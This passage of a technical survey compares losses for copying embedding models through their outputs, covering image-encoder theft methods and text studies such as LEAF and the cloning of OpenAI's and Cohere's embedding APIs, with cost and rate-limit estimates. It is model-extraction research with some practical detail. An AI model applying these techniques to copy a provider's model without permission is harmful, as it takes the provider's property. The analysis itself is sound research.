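Contrastive losses may have performed better because they get more information from each batch, because they ignore the length of the teacher's vectors, or because researchers often combined them with augmentation (training on randomly altered images). The MSE students may also have been poorly trained.

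Liu and colleagues tested augmentation without a contrastive loss. For each image, their method, StolenEncoder, minimises the distance between the teacher's vector for the original and the student's vector for the original, plus 20 times the distance between that same teacher vector and the student's vector for an altered version. In the main test, a ResNet-34 student copied a ResNet-18 teacher trained on CIFAR10, using photographs from ImageNet as queries. The downstream task was GTSRB, and its classifier had two hidden layers instead of the usual single linear layer.

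| Training method | Queries | Accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on the same images, without a teacher | 0 | 71.4% |
| Distance loss, original images only | 2,500 | 51.5% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.2% |
| StolenEncoder, but with every altered image sent to the teacher | 252,500 | 79.1% |

Augmentation raised accuracy by almost 28 points without extra queries. Without augmentation, copying the teacher gave a worse encoder than training one from scratch on the same 2,500 images. The last row shows that reusing the original image's vector did not lower accuracy here.

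The type of alteration hardly mattered. Horizontal flips alone brought the student to 76.9%, and random colour changes alone to 78.5%.

But the version without augmentation also dropped the second part of the loss, which had a weight of 20, so the total weight on the distances fell from 21 to 1. With the plain gradient step that the paper describes, this also makes each training step much smaller. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the full method's accuracy only from 79.4% to 72.2%, so smaller steps probably explain only part of the gap.

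*Can't Steal?* compared several copying methods on one CIFAR10 teacher, with CIFAR10 as the downstream task. The paper's own method, Cont-Steal, combines augmentation with a contrastive loss.

| Method | CIFAR10 queries | STL10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 79.0% | 50.0% |
| StolenEncoder | 80.8% | 76.7% |
| InfoNCE | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Cont-Steal | 85.4% | 82.8% |

When the queries came from the teacher's training collection, all four methods scored within about six points of each other. With STL10 queries, Cont-Steal beat plain MSE by 32.8 points, and StolenEncoder, which uses a distance loss and augmentation, beat it by 26.7. Most of Cont-Steal's advantage over plain MSE therefore did not require a contrastive loss.

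A contrastive loss can beat MSE without augmentation, however. In the 9,000-query experiments by Dziedzic and colleagues, the InfoNCE students did much better than the MSE students on several tasks, although neither group used augmentation. The InfoNCE student in the table above probably trained without it too, since *Can't Steal?* lists augmentation as one of the differences between Cont-Steal and earlier methods.

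### Comparing images within a batch

Cont-Steal makes two altered versions of each image and sends one to the teacher and the other to the student. Its loss pulls the two resulting vectors together and pushes the student's vector away from both models' vectors for the other images in the batch. Those other vectors are meant to serve as reference points that help fix each image's position.

With STL10 as both the query set and the downstream task, Cont-Steal reached an accuracy of 0.714 when copying a SimCLR teacher, compared with 0.457 for MSE. The two methods differed in augmentation and number of queries as well as in loss. The MSE student needs only one teacher vector per image, which it can reuse throughout training. Cont-Steal sends the teacher a newly altered version of each image on every pass through the data, so 100 passes over 2,500 images require 250,000 queries.

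To isolate the value of the extra comparisons, the researchers removed some of them in a test with a different teacher and STL10 queries, and accuracy fell from 0.811 to 0.320. According to the text, they removed the comparisons among the student's own vectors, but the table labels the missing part as the comparisons with the teacher's vectors. The text's explanation is hard to accept without a further experiment, because ordinary InfoNCE also lacks comparisons among student vectors and still did well in the side-by-side test.

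*Refine, Discriminate and Align* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of queries. Its method, RDA, sends the teacher ten altered crops of each image before training and stores the average of the ten output vectors. The student then learns to match this average for any altered crop of the image.

For squared error, replacing ten targets with their average doesn't change the best answer. If v₁ to v₁₀ are the teacher's vectors, p is their average and s is the student's vector, then

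average of ‖s − vᵢ‖² = ‖s − p‖² + average of ‖vᵢ − p‖²

The last term does not depend on the student. RDA uses a more complicated loss, so the equivalence is not exact there, but averaging still keeps the student's target the same on every pass.

RDA's loss combines a contrastive loss much like Cont-Steal's with an aligning loss, which is the logarithm of the squared error minus the logarithm of a rescaled cosine similarity. Because of the logarithm, the same reduction in squared error lowers the loss more when the error is already small. For example, a fall in squared error from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.29, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it by only 0.12.

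Wu and colleagues compared the methods on a CIFAR10 teacher, using the same 2,500 photographs for each. The last column is the student's accuracy as a share of the teacher's, averaged over seven downstream tasks.

| Method | Queries | Share of the teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain matching of vectors | 2,500 | 64.0% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 82.1% |
| RDA, one query per image | 2,500 | 89.8% |
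| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 88.5% |
| RDA, ten queries per image | 25,000 | 93.7% |

RDA matched Cont-Steal with a hundredth of the queries, so Cont-Steal's constant querying was not essential to good results.

For a fixed number of queries, using new images worked better than using extra crops of old ones. With 2,500 queries, RDA reached 76.4% accuracy on CIFAR10 when each query was a different image, but 65.4% when the queries were five crops each of 500 images. StolenEncoder reached 72.0% with 2,500 different images.

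### Length and direction

Dziedzic and colleagues reported distances above 2. Two unit-length vectors can be at most 2 apart, so their teachers did not return unit-length vectors. In those experiments, MSE therefore also penalised errors in length, which cosine loss does not penalise.

Vector length also affects how strongly each image influences training. Suppose the teacher returns (0.6, 0.8) for one image and (6, 8) for another, and the student returns (0.8, 0.6) and (8, 6). The cosine similarity between teacher and student is 0.96 for both images. But the MSE is 0.04 for the first and 4 for the second, and the gradient with respect to the student's coordinates is ten times as large for the second. Training with MSE therefore mainly reduces the error on images with long vectors. An optimiser such as Adam can compensate if the vectors are all long or all short, but not if their lengths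 differ from image to image.

*SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) compared MSE with cosine loss and mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. The teachers were three public ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL, and the queries were 50,000 unlabelled STL10 images. Cosine loss performed best in most settings. With the MoCo v2 teacher, students trained with MSE or mean absolute error scored below 50% on all four downstream tasks, while the teacher scored 71% to 94%.

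Cong and colleagues attribute the cosine loss's success to its built-in rescaling. With that loss, their students came very close to some teachers. On STL10, the student of the BYOL teacher scored 94.6%, and the teacher scored 94.8%. None of these three losses is contrastive, so a student can do very well without comparisons between images.

The cleanest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who changed only the loss in RDA and kept the images, stored averages and augmentation the same.

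| Loss | CIFAR10 | GTSRB | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 65.7% | 32.8% | 61.0% |
| InfoNCE | 74.0% | 58.8% | 69.4% |
| Cosine | 80.2% | 55.5% | 72.5% |
| RDA's contrastive loss alone | 75.5% | 65.8% | 72.2% |
| RDA's aligning loss alone | 79.7% | 56.0% | 72.6% |
| Full RDA loss | 79.4% | 62.8% | 73.3% |

MSE came last even with augmentation, so a lack of augmentation cannot be the only reason it did poorly elsewhere. Plain cosine loss beat InfoNCE by three points on average and came within a point of the full method. In these experiments, ignoring the magnitude of the embeddings mattered more than comparing images with one another.

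Comparisons between images did help on GTSRB, a traffic sign task that resembles neither the query images nor the teacher's training data. Wu and colleagues think direct matching fits the query images too closely, and that this hurts most on such tasks. When they increased the weight of the aligning loss, accuracy rose on CIFAR10 and SVHN but fell on GTSRB.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. For three teachers, StolenEncoder scored 15 to 18 points higher on GTSRB with Euclidean distance than with cosine loss. For the CIFAR10 teacher, it scored 79.4% with Euclidean distance and 61.1% with cosine loss. Liu and colleagues argue that cosine loss lets the student's vectors differ greatly from the teacher's in length. That is true, but the downstream classifier was trained on the student's own vectors, so it did not need the teacher's lengths.

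Two details of the experiment may account for the conflict. Liu and colleagues describe their loss as the standard Euclidean distance, which is not squared, so long vectors dominate it less than they dominate MSE. Their downstream classifier was slow to train, reaching 62.5% after 100 passes through the data and 79.4% after 500. If the cosine student returned unusually short vectors, the classifier might have needed even longer, but this is a guess because the paper does not report the vectors' lengths.

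### How well the MSE students were trained

A loss can look bad because the researchers chose settings that suit a different loss. *Can't Steal?* trained with one learning rate and batch size, then showed that Cont-Steal was stable when those settings changed, but it reports no similar test for MSE. Liu and colleagues kept their default settings when they switched to cosine loss, so the cosine student may have been at a disadvantage in their experiment.

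Wu and colleagues checked whether the competing methods did worse because they had trained too briefly. They gave these methods 300 passes through the data instead of 100, by which point their accuracy had levelled off, and RDA was still ahead on CIFAR10. Longer training therefore did not let plain vector matching catch up, although a better learning rate might have.

Results for KL divergence vary widely between implementations. To use it, a copier has to convert the embedding to probabilities, as if it were a list of class scores. Liu and colleagues got 9.5% on GTSRB from a closely related method, and *Can't Steal?* reports 16% to 20% on CIFAR10. In Wu and colleagues' test, KL divergence scored 77.4% on CIFAR10 and beat MSE by almost ten points on average. The loss failed in the first two papers and did well in the third, so its performance clearly depends on details such as scale, temperature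 and augmentation.

The most useful experiment missing from these loss comparisons is to train a student with MSE while rescaling both its vectors and the teacher's to length one, so that the loss no longer depends on their original lengths. If that student matched the cosine and contrastive students, length would explain most of MSE's disadvantage.

### Larger encoders and harder tasks

Several of the methods also worked on large public encoders, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Liu and colleagues copied CLIP's image encoder with 113,000 queries and 54 hours on one GPU, whereas training the original took 432 hours on 592 GPUs. On four downstream tasks, the copy's accuracy was between 93% and 101% of the original's.

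*Can't Steal?* compared Cont-Steal with MSE on CLIP and on a vision transformer (ViT). With STL10 queries, agreement with the ViT teacher was 94.2% for Cont-Steal and 55.3% for MSE. For CLIP, the figures were 90.5% and 55.0%. As in the paper's other tests, the two methods differed in augmentation and query count as well as loss.

Wu and colleagues adjusted their loss for CLIP by giving the aligning loss 20 times the weight of the contrastive loss. They did this because CLIP's image vectors are less evenly spread than those of an encoder trained on images alone, perhaps because text shares the same space. A strong contrastive loss pushes the student's vectors toward an even spread that the teacher's vectors do not have.

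A student that scores well on tests with ten classes can still fall far short of its teacher on tests with more classes. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Wu and colleagues found that the RDA student kept only 57.4% of its teacher's accuracy, compared with 54.9% for Cont-Steal and 31.4% for plain vector matching. On a dataset of 101 kinds of food, RDA and Cont-Steal both kept about 80%, while plain vector matching kept 29%.

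These loss comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because they used ResNet teachers and training methods from around 2020. Later work has turned to other problems, such as copying encoders whose owners deliberately alter the outputs (*BESA*, 2025).

Squared error on embeddings is still used for current vision models. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) trains CLIP further on a small dataset. Contrastive training alone tends to distort CLIP's image vectors, so the paper uses MSE to keep them close to those of a frozen copy. To learn from DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, it instead copies relations between vectors, because matching DINOv2's coordinates directly would damage the links between CLIP's images and text.

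If the hidden model returns unit-length vectors, as OpenAI's do, and the copier also rescales the student's output to unit length, MSE and cosine loss are equivalent. The 11-point gap between the two losses in Wu and colleagues' experiment should then largely disappear.

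## Experiments on text embedding models

Many text encoders return vectors of length one, which removes the differences in length that may have made MSE less effective on images. But text search is a demanding test of a copy, because a search engine compares the vectors directly, without a newly trained classifier to correct their errors. LEAF (Vujanic and Rückstieß, MongoDB, accepted at ACL 2026) tests plain regression under these conditions.

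### LEAF's student, data and results

LEAF's main teacher is arctic-embed-m-v1.5, a public search model with 109 million parameters. The student has 23 million parameters and starts from a small pre-trained transformer. It averages the token vectors, uses a linear layer to map the average to the teacher's embedding dimension, and rescales the result to length one. Training adjusts all the student's weights but uses only the teacher's outputs, so the method would also work on a hidden model.

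The training set contains about 4.7 million documents and 1.9 million queries. Most of the documents are web pages and news articles, and 800,000 are definitions and facts that a language model wrote for the project. The texts need no labels showing which document answers which query. In short trials, training on both queries and documents gave the best search results, followed by queries alone and then documents alone.

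Vujanic and Rückstieß computed each teacher vector once and stored it, then trained the student for 30 passes through the data. Each pass took about three hours on a single A100 GPU, which kept the run within a 100-hour budget. The loss was the unsquared length of the error vector, ‖s − t‖, and the paper's loss comparisons did not include the squared version. LEAF is therefore strong evidence for regression on embeddings but not a direct test of MSE.

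The table shows average search scores on 14 datasets from BEIR, a standard collection of search tests. The scores are nDCG over the first ten results, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model that encodes the documents | Model that encodes the queries | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 56.1 |
| Teacher | Student | 54.8 |
| Student | Student | 53.9 |
| arctic-embed-xs | arctic-embed-xs | 50.9 |

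The student kept 96.1% of the teacher's score when it encoded both queries and documents, and 97.7% when it encoded only the queries and the teacher encoded the documents. The second setup scored higher on 11 of the 14 datasets. It suits a search company, which encodes each document once but encodes new queries constantly. On an ordinary processor, the student encoded queries 7.3 times as fast as the teacher.

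The last row shows a model of the student's size, trained with the same contrastive method and data as the teacher. Vujanic and Rückstieß conclude that small models are better at imitating a good arrangement of vectors than at learning one without a teacher. The three-point gap supports this, but LEAF's student also trained on different texts, which may account for part of the gap. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 is evidence against their conclusion, since it improved when a contrastive loss replaced distillation late in training.

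A second LEAF student, also with 23 million parameters, copied a general-purpose teacher with 335 million. It kept 95.8% of the teacher's average score across seven kinds of task. The student scored 76.9 on classification, close to the teacher's 79.1, but only 47.3 on search, where the teacher scored 55.4. Using the teacher's document vectors raised the student's search score to 51.8, still below the 52.7 scored by arctic-embed-xs.

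Other projects have trained small query encoders to search a larger model's document vectors. *HARNESS-LM* (2026), a paper on search advertising, trained a query encoder with 0.6 billion parameters on the distance between its vectors and those of a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The encoder recovered the teacher's search quality. *NanoVDR* (2026) trained a text-only student to match a vision-language model's vectors for text queries. The student can search the teacher's embeddings of document images, even though it was trained without images.

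### How search tolerates the remaining error

At the end of training, the average error of LEAF's main student was still about 0.3, or 17 degrees. Two errors of that size could in theory change a similarity score by 0.6, but the changes in a worked example were much smaller. In a search of 100,000 news articles for "best marvel movie", nine of the student's top ten results were also in the teacher's. Among those nine, the largest change in similarity was about 0.06, which moved an article from fourth place to second. When the teacher encoded the articles, the scores of articles in both lists changed by at most 0.02.

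Vujanic and Rückstieß attribute such results to the system's "robustness margin". They infer this margin from their plot of search scores against average error, where a straight line through the data reaches the teacher's score before the error reaches zero.

However, none of the points lies inside the proposed margin, because no student had an average error much below 0.3. A perfect copy must score the same as the teacher, so the line cannot continue to rise all the way to zero error. The data fit both the hypothesis, which predicts that scores level off early, and the alternative that they improve more slowly until the error reaches zero. They do show that a student with an error of 0.3 can retain most of the teacher's search quality.

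Errors also varied widely between texts. The worst document errors exceeded 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees. Many of the hardest texts contained technical terms, mathematical notation, computer code or languages other than English. Vujanic and Rückstieß note that their training data lacked such texts. A customer who used the copy to search scientific papers might therefore get worse results than the average error suggests.

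### Truncated and rounded vectors

LEAF's teacher produces Matryoshka embeddings, which remain useful when truncated. They also remain useful when quantised, meaning that each coordinate is stored with fewer bits. The student inherited both properties without being trained for them. When Vujanic and Rückstieß truncated or quantised the vectors, the student's search scores fell in almost the same proportion as the teacher's.

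Mean squared error compares the vectors coordinate by coordinate, so a student whose full vector is close to the teacher's is also close on the first 256 coordinates. Dropping the other coordinates cannot increase the length of the error. The relative error may still grow, since truncation also shortens the teacher's vector. It stays the same if the retained coordinates account for the same share of the squared error as of the teacher's squared length, because both lengths then shrink by the same factor.

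The most extreme form of quantisation keeps only each coordinate's sign. The student's sign differs from the teacher's when the student's error in that coordinate is larger than the teacher's value and has the opposite sign. If the coordinates behave like random draws from a normal distribution, an angle of 17 degrees between the student's and teacher's embeddings changes about 17/180 of the signs, or one in ten.

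A rotated copy would preserve every similarity between full vectors but could lose the teacher's robustness to truncation and rounding, because both operations depend on which coordinates hold which information. Vujanic and Rückstieß make the same objection to the common practice of compressing the teacher's vectors with PCA before training the student.

### Batch size and internal states

LEAF's student had an average error of 0.421 after one pass through the training data with the usual batches of 32 texts, and 0.459 with batches of 256. The larger batches meant only 25,000 updates instead of 200,000, so the number of updates may matter more than the batch size itself. Either way, the result helps someone copying a model with one GPU, because smaller batches need less memory.

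The owner of a teacher model can also train the student to match the teacher's internal states, which customers never see. Vujanic and Rückstieß adapted three losses that do this from earlier methods for compressing language models and added each to their own loss. All three require both models to split text into tokens the same way, and two also require the models to have the same number of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that compare tokens with one another).

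After one pass through the data, the student trained on output vectors alone scored 60.7 on a small search test, while the students trained with an extra loss scored 53.7 to 55.3. Vujanic and Rückstieß call the result counterintuitive, since the extra losses give the student more information about the teacher. Longer training or different loss weights might change the result, but it suggests that a copier may lose little by seeing only the final vectors.

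The four students had very similar average errors, but their search scores spanned more than five points. Average error is therefore an imperfect guide to search quality, which is another reason for caution about the robustness margin. A small test can also exaggerate differences in search scores.

### The converter that needed extra losses

In *Embedding-Converter*, Yoon and Arık (2025) came to a less favourable conclusion about regression. They wanted customers to be able to change encoders without re-embedding all their documents. Their converter is a four-layer network that predicts one encoder's vector for a text from another encoder's vector, without using the text itself.

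They found regression alone "insufficient" and added two losses. The first takes random pairs of texts and penalises any difference between their distance after conversion to the target encoder's space and their distance in the target encoder's own embeddings. The second does the same for each text and its 100 nearest neighbours. The table shows search scores for converting documents from Google's Gecko 003 encoder to Gecko 004.

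| Vectors | Search score |
|---|---|
| Gecko 003 | 0.504 |
| Converted, regression only | 0.522 |
| Converted, all three losses | 0.537 |
| Gecko 004 | 0.548 |

According to the paper's caption, the two converter scores come from a different set of tests, but the score with all three losses matches the converter's average on the eight BEIR datasets used for the other rows. If all four scores come from those datasets, the regression loss alone closed about 40% of the gap between the encoders, and all three losses together closed about 75%. The regression loss was mean absolute error, so this experiment did not test MSE either.

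Vujanic and Rückstieß think their result differed because Yoon and Arık kept both encoders frozen and trained only the converter. The converter's size alone cannot explain the difference, because it has 35 million parameters, more than LEAF's entire student, and a version five times as large scored slightly lower, at 0.533.

The more important difference is that LEAF's student takes the text as input, while the converter has only the first encoder's embedding and can't recover information missing from it. If Gecko 003 gives two sentences the same vector, the converter must also give them the same vector, even if Gecko 004 places them far apart.

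However, the extra losses raised the score by 1.5 points without giving the converter any more information about the texts. Missing information can explain this gain only indirectly, by making an exact match impossible. If an exact match were possible, it would bring all three losses to zero, so the choice of loss would not affect the best possible result. Otherwise, each loss leads to a different compromise, and one that preserves distances may be better for search than one that only reduces coordinate errors.

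The same argument could apply to LEAF, whose student also didn't match its teacher exactly. Losses that preserve the distances between texts might have improved the student, but Vujanic and Rückstieß tested only additional losses based on internal states. Their explanation for the different results is therefore plausible but unproven.

The converter also received far fewer training updates than LEAF's student, 50,000 compared with about six million. When Yoon and Arık trained the converter on a single collection of web search queries and passages instead of 14 varied datasets, its score fell to 0.519, slightly below the score with regression alone. A decisive test would train both kinds of network on the same texts and with the same teacher, with and without the extra losses.

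### Other failures of direct matching

Trinh, Menghani and Vee (2025), in *GUIDE*, tried to improve language models with 400 million and one billion parameters by having them imitate a teacher with 4.2 billion. They trained each student to predict the next token as usual, and added an MSE loss between its last-layer vector for each token and the teacher's. They report that this made the students worse but give no figures.

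The teacher's vectors were longer than the student's, so a learned matrix M shortened them:

loss = MSE(s, tM)

GUIDE applies the learned layer M to the teacher's vector t, whereas LEAF applies its learned layer to the student's vector and keeps the teacher's vector fixed. Training in GUIDE can therefore lower the loss by changing the target, tM. If tM is (0.6, 0.8) and the student returns (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.08. Shrinking both M and the student's vector to a tenth of their size reduces the squared distance to 0.0008, although the angle between the vectors is unchanged. M can also discard directions that are hard for the student to match.

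The next-token loss discourages a complete collapse to zero, and Trinh and colleagues did not report whether any shrinkage occurred. Their result is a reason for caution about using a learned projection this way in language-model training. It is only weak evidence against copying an encoder's final vectors, because their students were trained on a different task, next-token prediction, and the matching loss was only added to it.

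In another case, the teacher's own vectors were unsuitable for the task. *Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility* (2026) uses embeddings in a diffusion model, which generates text by turning random noise into vectors and then decoding them into words. The entropy of the generated text, a measure of its variety, was 5.26 with an MSE student's vectors, compared with 5.44 for real text. The teacher's vectors also fell short of real text, so the MSE student had copied this limitation. A student trained with KL divergence on the teacher's probabilities reached the level of real text.

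### How many texts a copier needs

LEAF required vectors for more than six million texts, but it was designed to produce a strong small model, not to minimize queries. Earlier work on model theft used fewer queries. In *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) copied transformer sentence encoders with up to 40 times fewer queries than the teachers had training examples. At that ratio, copying an encoder trained on one million examples would take 25,000 queries. Copying also took much less computation than the original training. The ratio is a best case, and it does not measure how closely the copy matched the teacher.

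In *TALAS*, a more recent paper, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used only 15,000 sentences from three datasets. They stored the teacher's vectors for these sentences and trained students without running the teacher again. They tested the students on nine datasets covering classification, comparison of sentence pairs and similarity ratings. The middle column gives the average score of students trained on the same sentences with a contrastive loss and no teacher.

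| Teacher and size of student | No teacher | TALAS | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, 22 million parameters | 68.8 | 74.8 | 79.3 |
| BGE-M3, 66 million | 70.4 | 76.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, 109 million | 71.5 | 78.8 | 81.2 |

The students kept 94% to 97% of their teachers' scores. However, none of the tests measured search, and the training sentences came from three of the nine datasets.

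TALAS extends plain matching with a cosine loss that compares the stored teacher vector with vectors from several of the student's upper layers. Each of these layers has its own linear layer to convert its vector to the teacher's dimension. Matching the top two layers worked best. TALAS then trains each lower layer to reproduce the pattern of similarities in the layer above it. It also adds a contrastive loss and uses the ASAM optimiser, which favours weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly.

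The gains from these additions varied. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, a student trained with the contrastive loss and vector matching scored 74.9. ASAM raised this to 78.1, and matching adjacent layers brought it to 78.8. With BGE-M3, the corresponding scores were 76.2, 76.1 and 76.6, so ASAM made almost no difference. ASAM also nearly doubles the time per training step.

The paper reports a "catastrophic" drop when training leaves out the teacher's vectors. But for two of the three pairs, the scores behind this claim come from untrained students. Adding vector matching to the contrastive loss gained 3 to 6 points over the trained students in the table's middle column.

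Dao and colleagues also compared TALAS with methods that match the teacher's vectors for individual tokens. Those methods had to run the teacher during training. They took about three times as long per step as TALAS with ASAM, had a peak memory use of more than 12 gigabytes compared with about 4.5, and had lower average scores. Like LEAF's test of internal states, this suggests that a good student can be trained without access to the teacher's internals.

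### Matching similarity scores

The smallest model in *Giga-Embeddings*, with 480 million parameters, learned to match its teacher's similarity scores instead of its vectors. Each query came with eight candidate documents. The score-matching term had a weight of 0.3 in the loss, and a contrastive term on labelled examples made up the rest.

The added distillation raised the student's scores by 0.09 points on English tasks, 0.12 on Russian and 0.22 on code. The scores came from single training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. The Persian search model in *Yalda-Embedding* gained far more from a similar method. Its average score rose from 0.481 with contrastive training alone to 0.549 with distillation, and it improved on all eight tasks. Contrastive training alone had lowered the model's scores on two of those tasks, and distillation reversed both losses.

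These projects differed in language, data and teacher, so we can't tell from them why one student gained so much more. In *Yalda-Embedding*, giving distillation a quarter of the total weight raised the average by 3.1 points, and giving it three quarters raised it by 6.8. Neither comparison included a student trained by direct regression, so these results don't show which method copies better.

A student can be trained to match its teacher's scores even when their vectors have different numbers of coordinates. It can also be trained to match the teacher's vectors directly if a linear layer is added. *DistilVDR* (2026) uses such a layer to expand a student's 768 coordinates to its teacher's 4,096.

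Training on similarity scores can require more teacher vectors than direct matching. To compare a query with eight documents, the copier needs nine vectors from the teacher, while direct matching needs only the query's vector. *NanoVDR* avoided encoding its training images for this reason. The difference disappears if the copier already has the document vectors, because it can compute similarities between stored vectors without calling the teacher again.

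## Tests on commercial embedding services

Most of the teachers in the text experiments were public models whose design researchers could look up, but a customer of a commercial service sees only vectors, prices and some documentation. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024, revised 2025), Tamber, Xian and Lin copied two commercial models under those conditions, for an estimated cost of less than $300 each.

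### Teachers and students

The teachers were the best embedding models that OpenAI and Cohere sold at the time. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072 coordinates and accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 returns 1,024 coordinates and accepts up to 512 tokens. The companies reported nearly equal scores for them on a standard set of search tests, 55.4 and 55.0.

The students started from the public text encoder BERT, in its base size (110 million parameters) or its large size (340 million). Each student averages BERT's token vectors, and a linear layer converts the average to the length of the teacher's embeddings. Customers of Cohere's service specify whether a text is a query or a document, and the service may embed the two differently. The researchers therefore added "Query: " or "Document: " to the start of every student input.

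The texts came from MS MARCO, a collection of web passages and real search queries from Bing. The largest training set had 8.7 million text-vector pairs, and the researchers set aside another 500,000 texts to choose the best version of each student. Training on one GPU took about 104 hours for BERT base and 268 for BERT large.

The researchers trained the student with cosine loss. Both services return vectors of length one, and the researchers rescaled the student's vectors to match, so this loss was proportional to MSE. They used the AdamW optimiser, which largely cancels constant factors in the loss, so training with MSE on the rescaled vectors should have produced nearly the same student.

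### Search scores

The researchers tested the students on two sets of MS MARCO queries and on 17 BEIR collections, which cover other subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. The table gives average nDCG over the first ten results for the BERT large students.

| Who encodes what | Cohere, MS MARCO | Cohere, BEIR | OpenAI, MS MARCO | OpenAI, BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service encodes everything | 71.1 | 52.8 | 71.7 | 52.5 |
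| Student encodes queries only | 71.2 | 51.9 | 69.1 | 47.4 |
| Student encodes passages only | 71.6 | 47.3 | 69.9 | 49.7 |
| Student encodes both | 71.8 | 47.1 | 68.8 | 46.7 |

On MS MARCO, the copy of Cohere's model scored slightly higher than the original. The difference is small enough to be chance, or the student may have benefited from training only on that collection. On unfamiliar subjects, both students kept about 89% of their teacher's score when used alone. LEAF's much smaller student kept 96% on a similar set of tests, but it had a different teacher and was trained on more varied texts.

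The copies came closer to the original models when the test was whether relevant documents appeared anywhere in the first 100 results. On BEIR, the copy of Cohere's model scored 61.6, compared with 64.3 for the original, and the copy of OpenAI's model scored 61.8, compared with 66.8. A company that uses a second model to reorder the first 100 results might therefore notice little difference.

Searching the service's document vectors with the student's query vectors tests how closely the student matches the service. With Cohere, the student's query vectors did almost as well as the service's own. On TREC-COVID, a collection of questions about the pandemic, they scored 81.5 compared with 81.8 for Cohere's, even though MS MARCO and BERT both predate the pandemic. With OpenAI, the student's query vectors scored only 59.9 on the same collection, compared with 76.9 for the service's own.

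The Cohere student's errors were mainly in its passage vectors. On FEVER, a test of finding evidence for factual claims, its queries scored 87.8 and its passages 71.7, while the service scored 89.0. Longer documents may have caused some of the errors, since MS MARCO passages are usually only a couple of lines long. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI student did better with passages than with queries on the same collection.

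### Training-set size and cost

Smaller training sets produced weaker copies, especially of OpenAI's model. These are the average MS MARCO scores of BERT base students that encoded both queries and passages.

| Training pairs | Copy of Cohere's model | Copy of OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 67.5 | 59.4 |
| 400,000 | 69.8 | 64.9 |
| 8.7 million | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| Service itself | 71.1 | 71.7 |

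With 100,000 training pairs, the copy of Cohere's model reached 95% of the service's score. Adding more of the same kind of text helped only a little on other subjects. On the four BEIR collections for which the paper reports both training set sizes, the copy averaged 44.5 with 100,000 pairs and 47.4 with 87 times as many, compared with 53.1 for the service. Closing that gap probably requires different texts or a stronger model for the copy.

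Tamber and colleagues estimate that the vectors for the full dataset cost $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. GPU time, which they priced at $0.74 an hour, adds $198 for BERT large or $77 for BERT base. The most expensive copy cost about $286 and the cheapest about $145. At the same rates, the student trained on 100,000 pairs would have cost about $9, including the vectors for the 500,000 texts set aside.

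These estimates cover one successful training run and leave out salaries, failed attempts and the cost of encoding the test collections. But Cohere had published its model's vectors for MS MARCO and BEIR, so someone copying the model could have obtained much of the training data for free.

OpenAI's current usage limits would not slow such a project much. The lowest paid tier allows one million tokens a minute, according to the company's *text-embedding-3-large* page. Since $88 buys about 677 million tokens, a copier could collect all the vectors in about 11 hours by sending a few texts in each request.

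### Why the contrastive loss did worse

Contrastive losses usually beat MSE on image encoders, but Tamber and colleagues found that Cont-Steal's contrastive loss did worse than cosine loss when they trained BERT base students on 100,000 pairs from Cohere. Over six search collections, the student trained with cosine loss averaged 52.1. The contrastive students averaged 47.1 at a temperature of 0.05 and 21.2 at 0.01.

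The 26-point jump between the two temperatures suggests that an even higher one might have narrowed the gap. *Can't Steal?* does not give the temperature used in its experiments, so the researchers took two common values from work on search models.

A low temperature can stop training too early. Suppose the student's vector has a similarity of 0.8 to the correct teacher vector and 0.6 to another candidate. The other candidate's weight in the loss, relative to the correct one's, is exp(−0.2/τ), where τ is the temperature. This is about 0.018 at a temperature of 0.05, but about two billionths at 0.01. At the lower temperature the loss is practically zero, so training barely moves the student's vector closer to the teacher's, although the two are still 37 degrees apart.

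Tamber and colleagues suggest another cause. A contrastive loss may be unsuitable when the texts in a batch are similar, because it pushes the student's vector for one text away from the vectors for the others, even if the teacher placed them close together. But a random batch of 256 texts from such a varied collection should contain few pairs on the same subject, and the paper does not test whether removing similar texts helps.

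The students' starting point may also matter. BERT had already learned much about language before the copying began, whereas the image students generally started from random weights and had to learn useful features from the copying. Comparisons between examples may help more with learning features from scratch than with adjusting an encoder that already works.

Testing on search also favoured direct matching, because a search engine cannot correct for distortions in the student's vectors, while the newly trained classifiers in the image experiments could.

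Finally, MSE probably did worse on images partly because the vectors varied in length, which OpenAI's and Cohere's unit-length vectors do not. Nobody has separated these explanations. Doing so would require testing a range of temperatures and comparing students with and without pre-training.

### Shorter vectors and combined teachers

A BERT base student has a vector of only 768 coordinates before its final linear layer. Tamber and colleagues searched with these vectors instead of the full-length output and got about the same scores over six collections.

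| Student of | Full-length output | Inner vector (768) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's model (1,024 coordinates) | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| OpenAI's model (3,072 coordinates) | 53.3 | 53.8 |

The linear layer adds no information to the 768 numbers in each inner vector, but it can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the inner vectors might not have ranked documents as well as the layer's outputs. With OpenAI's model as teacher, using the inner vectors instead of the outputs cuts storage by three quarters. The inner vectors can't be used to search a database of the teacher's vectors, because the two have different coordinates.

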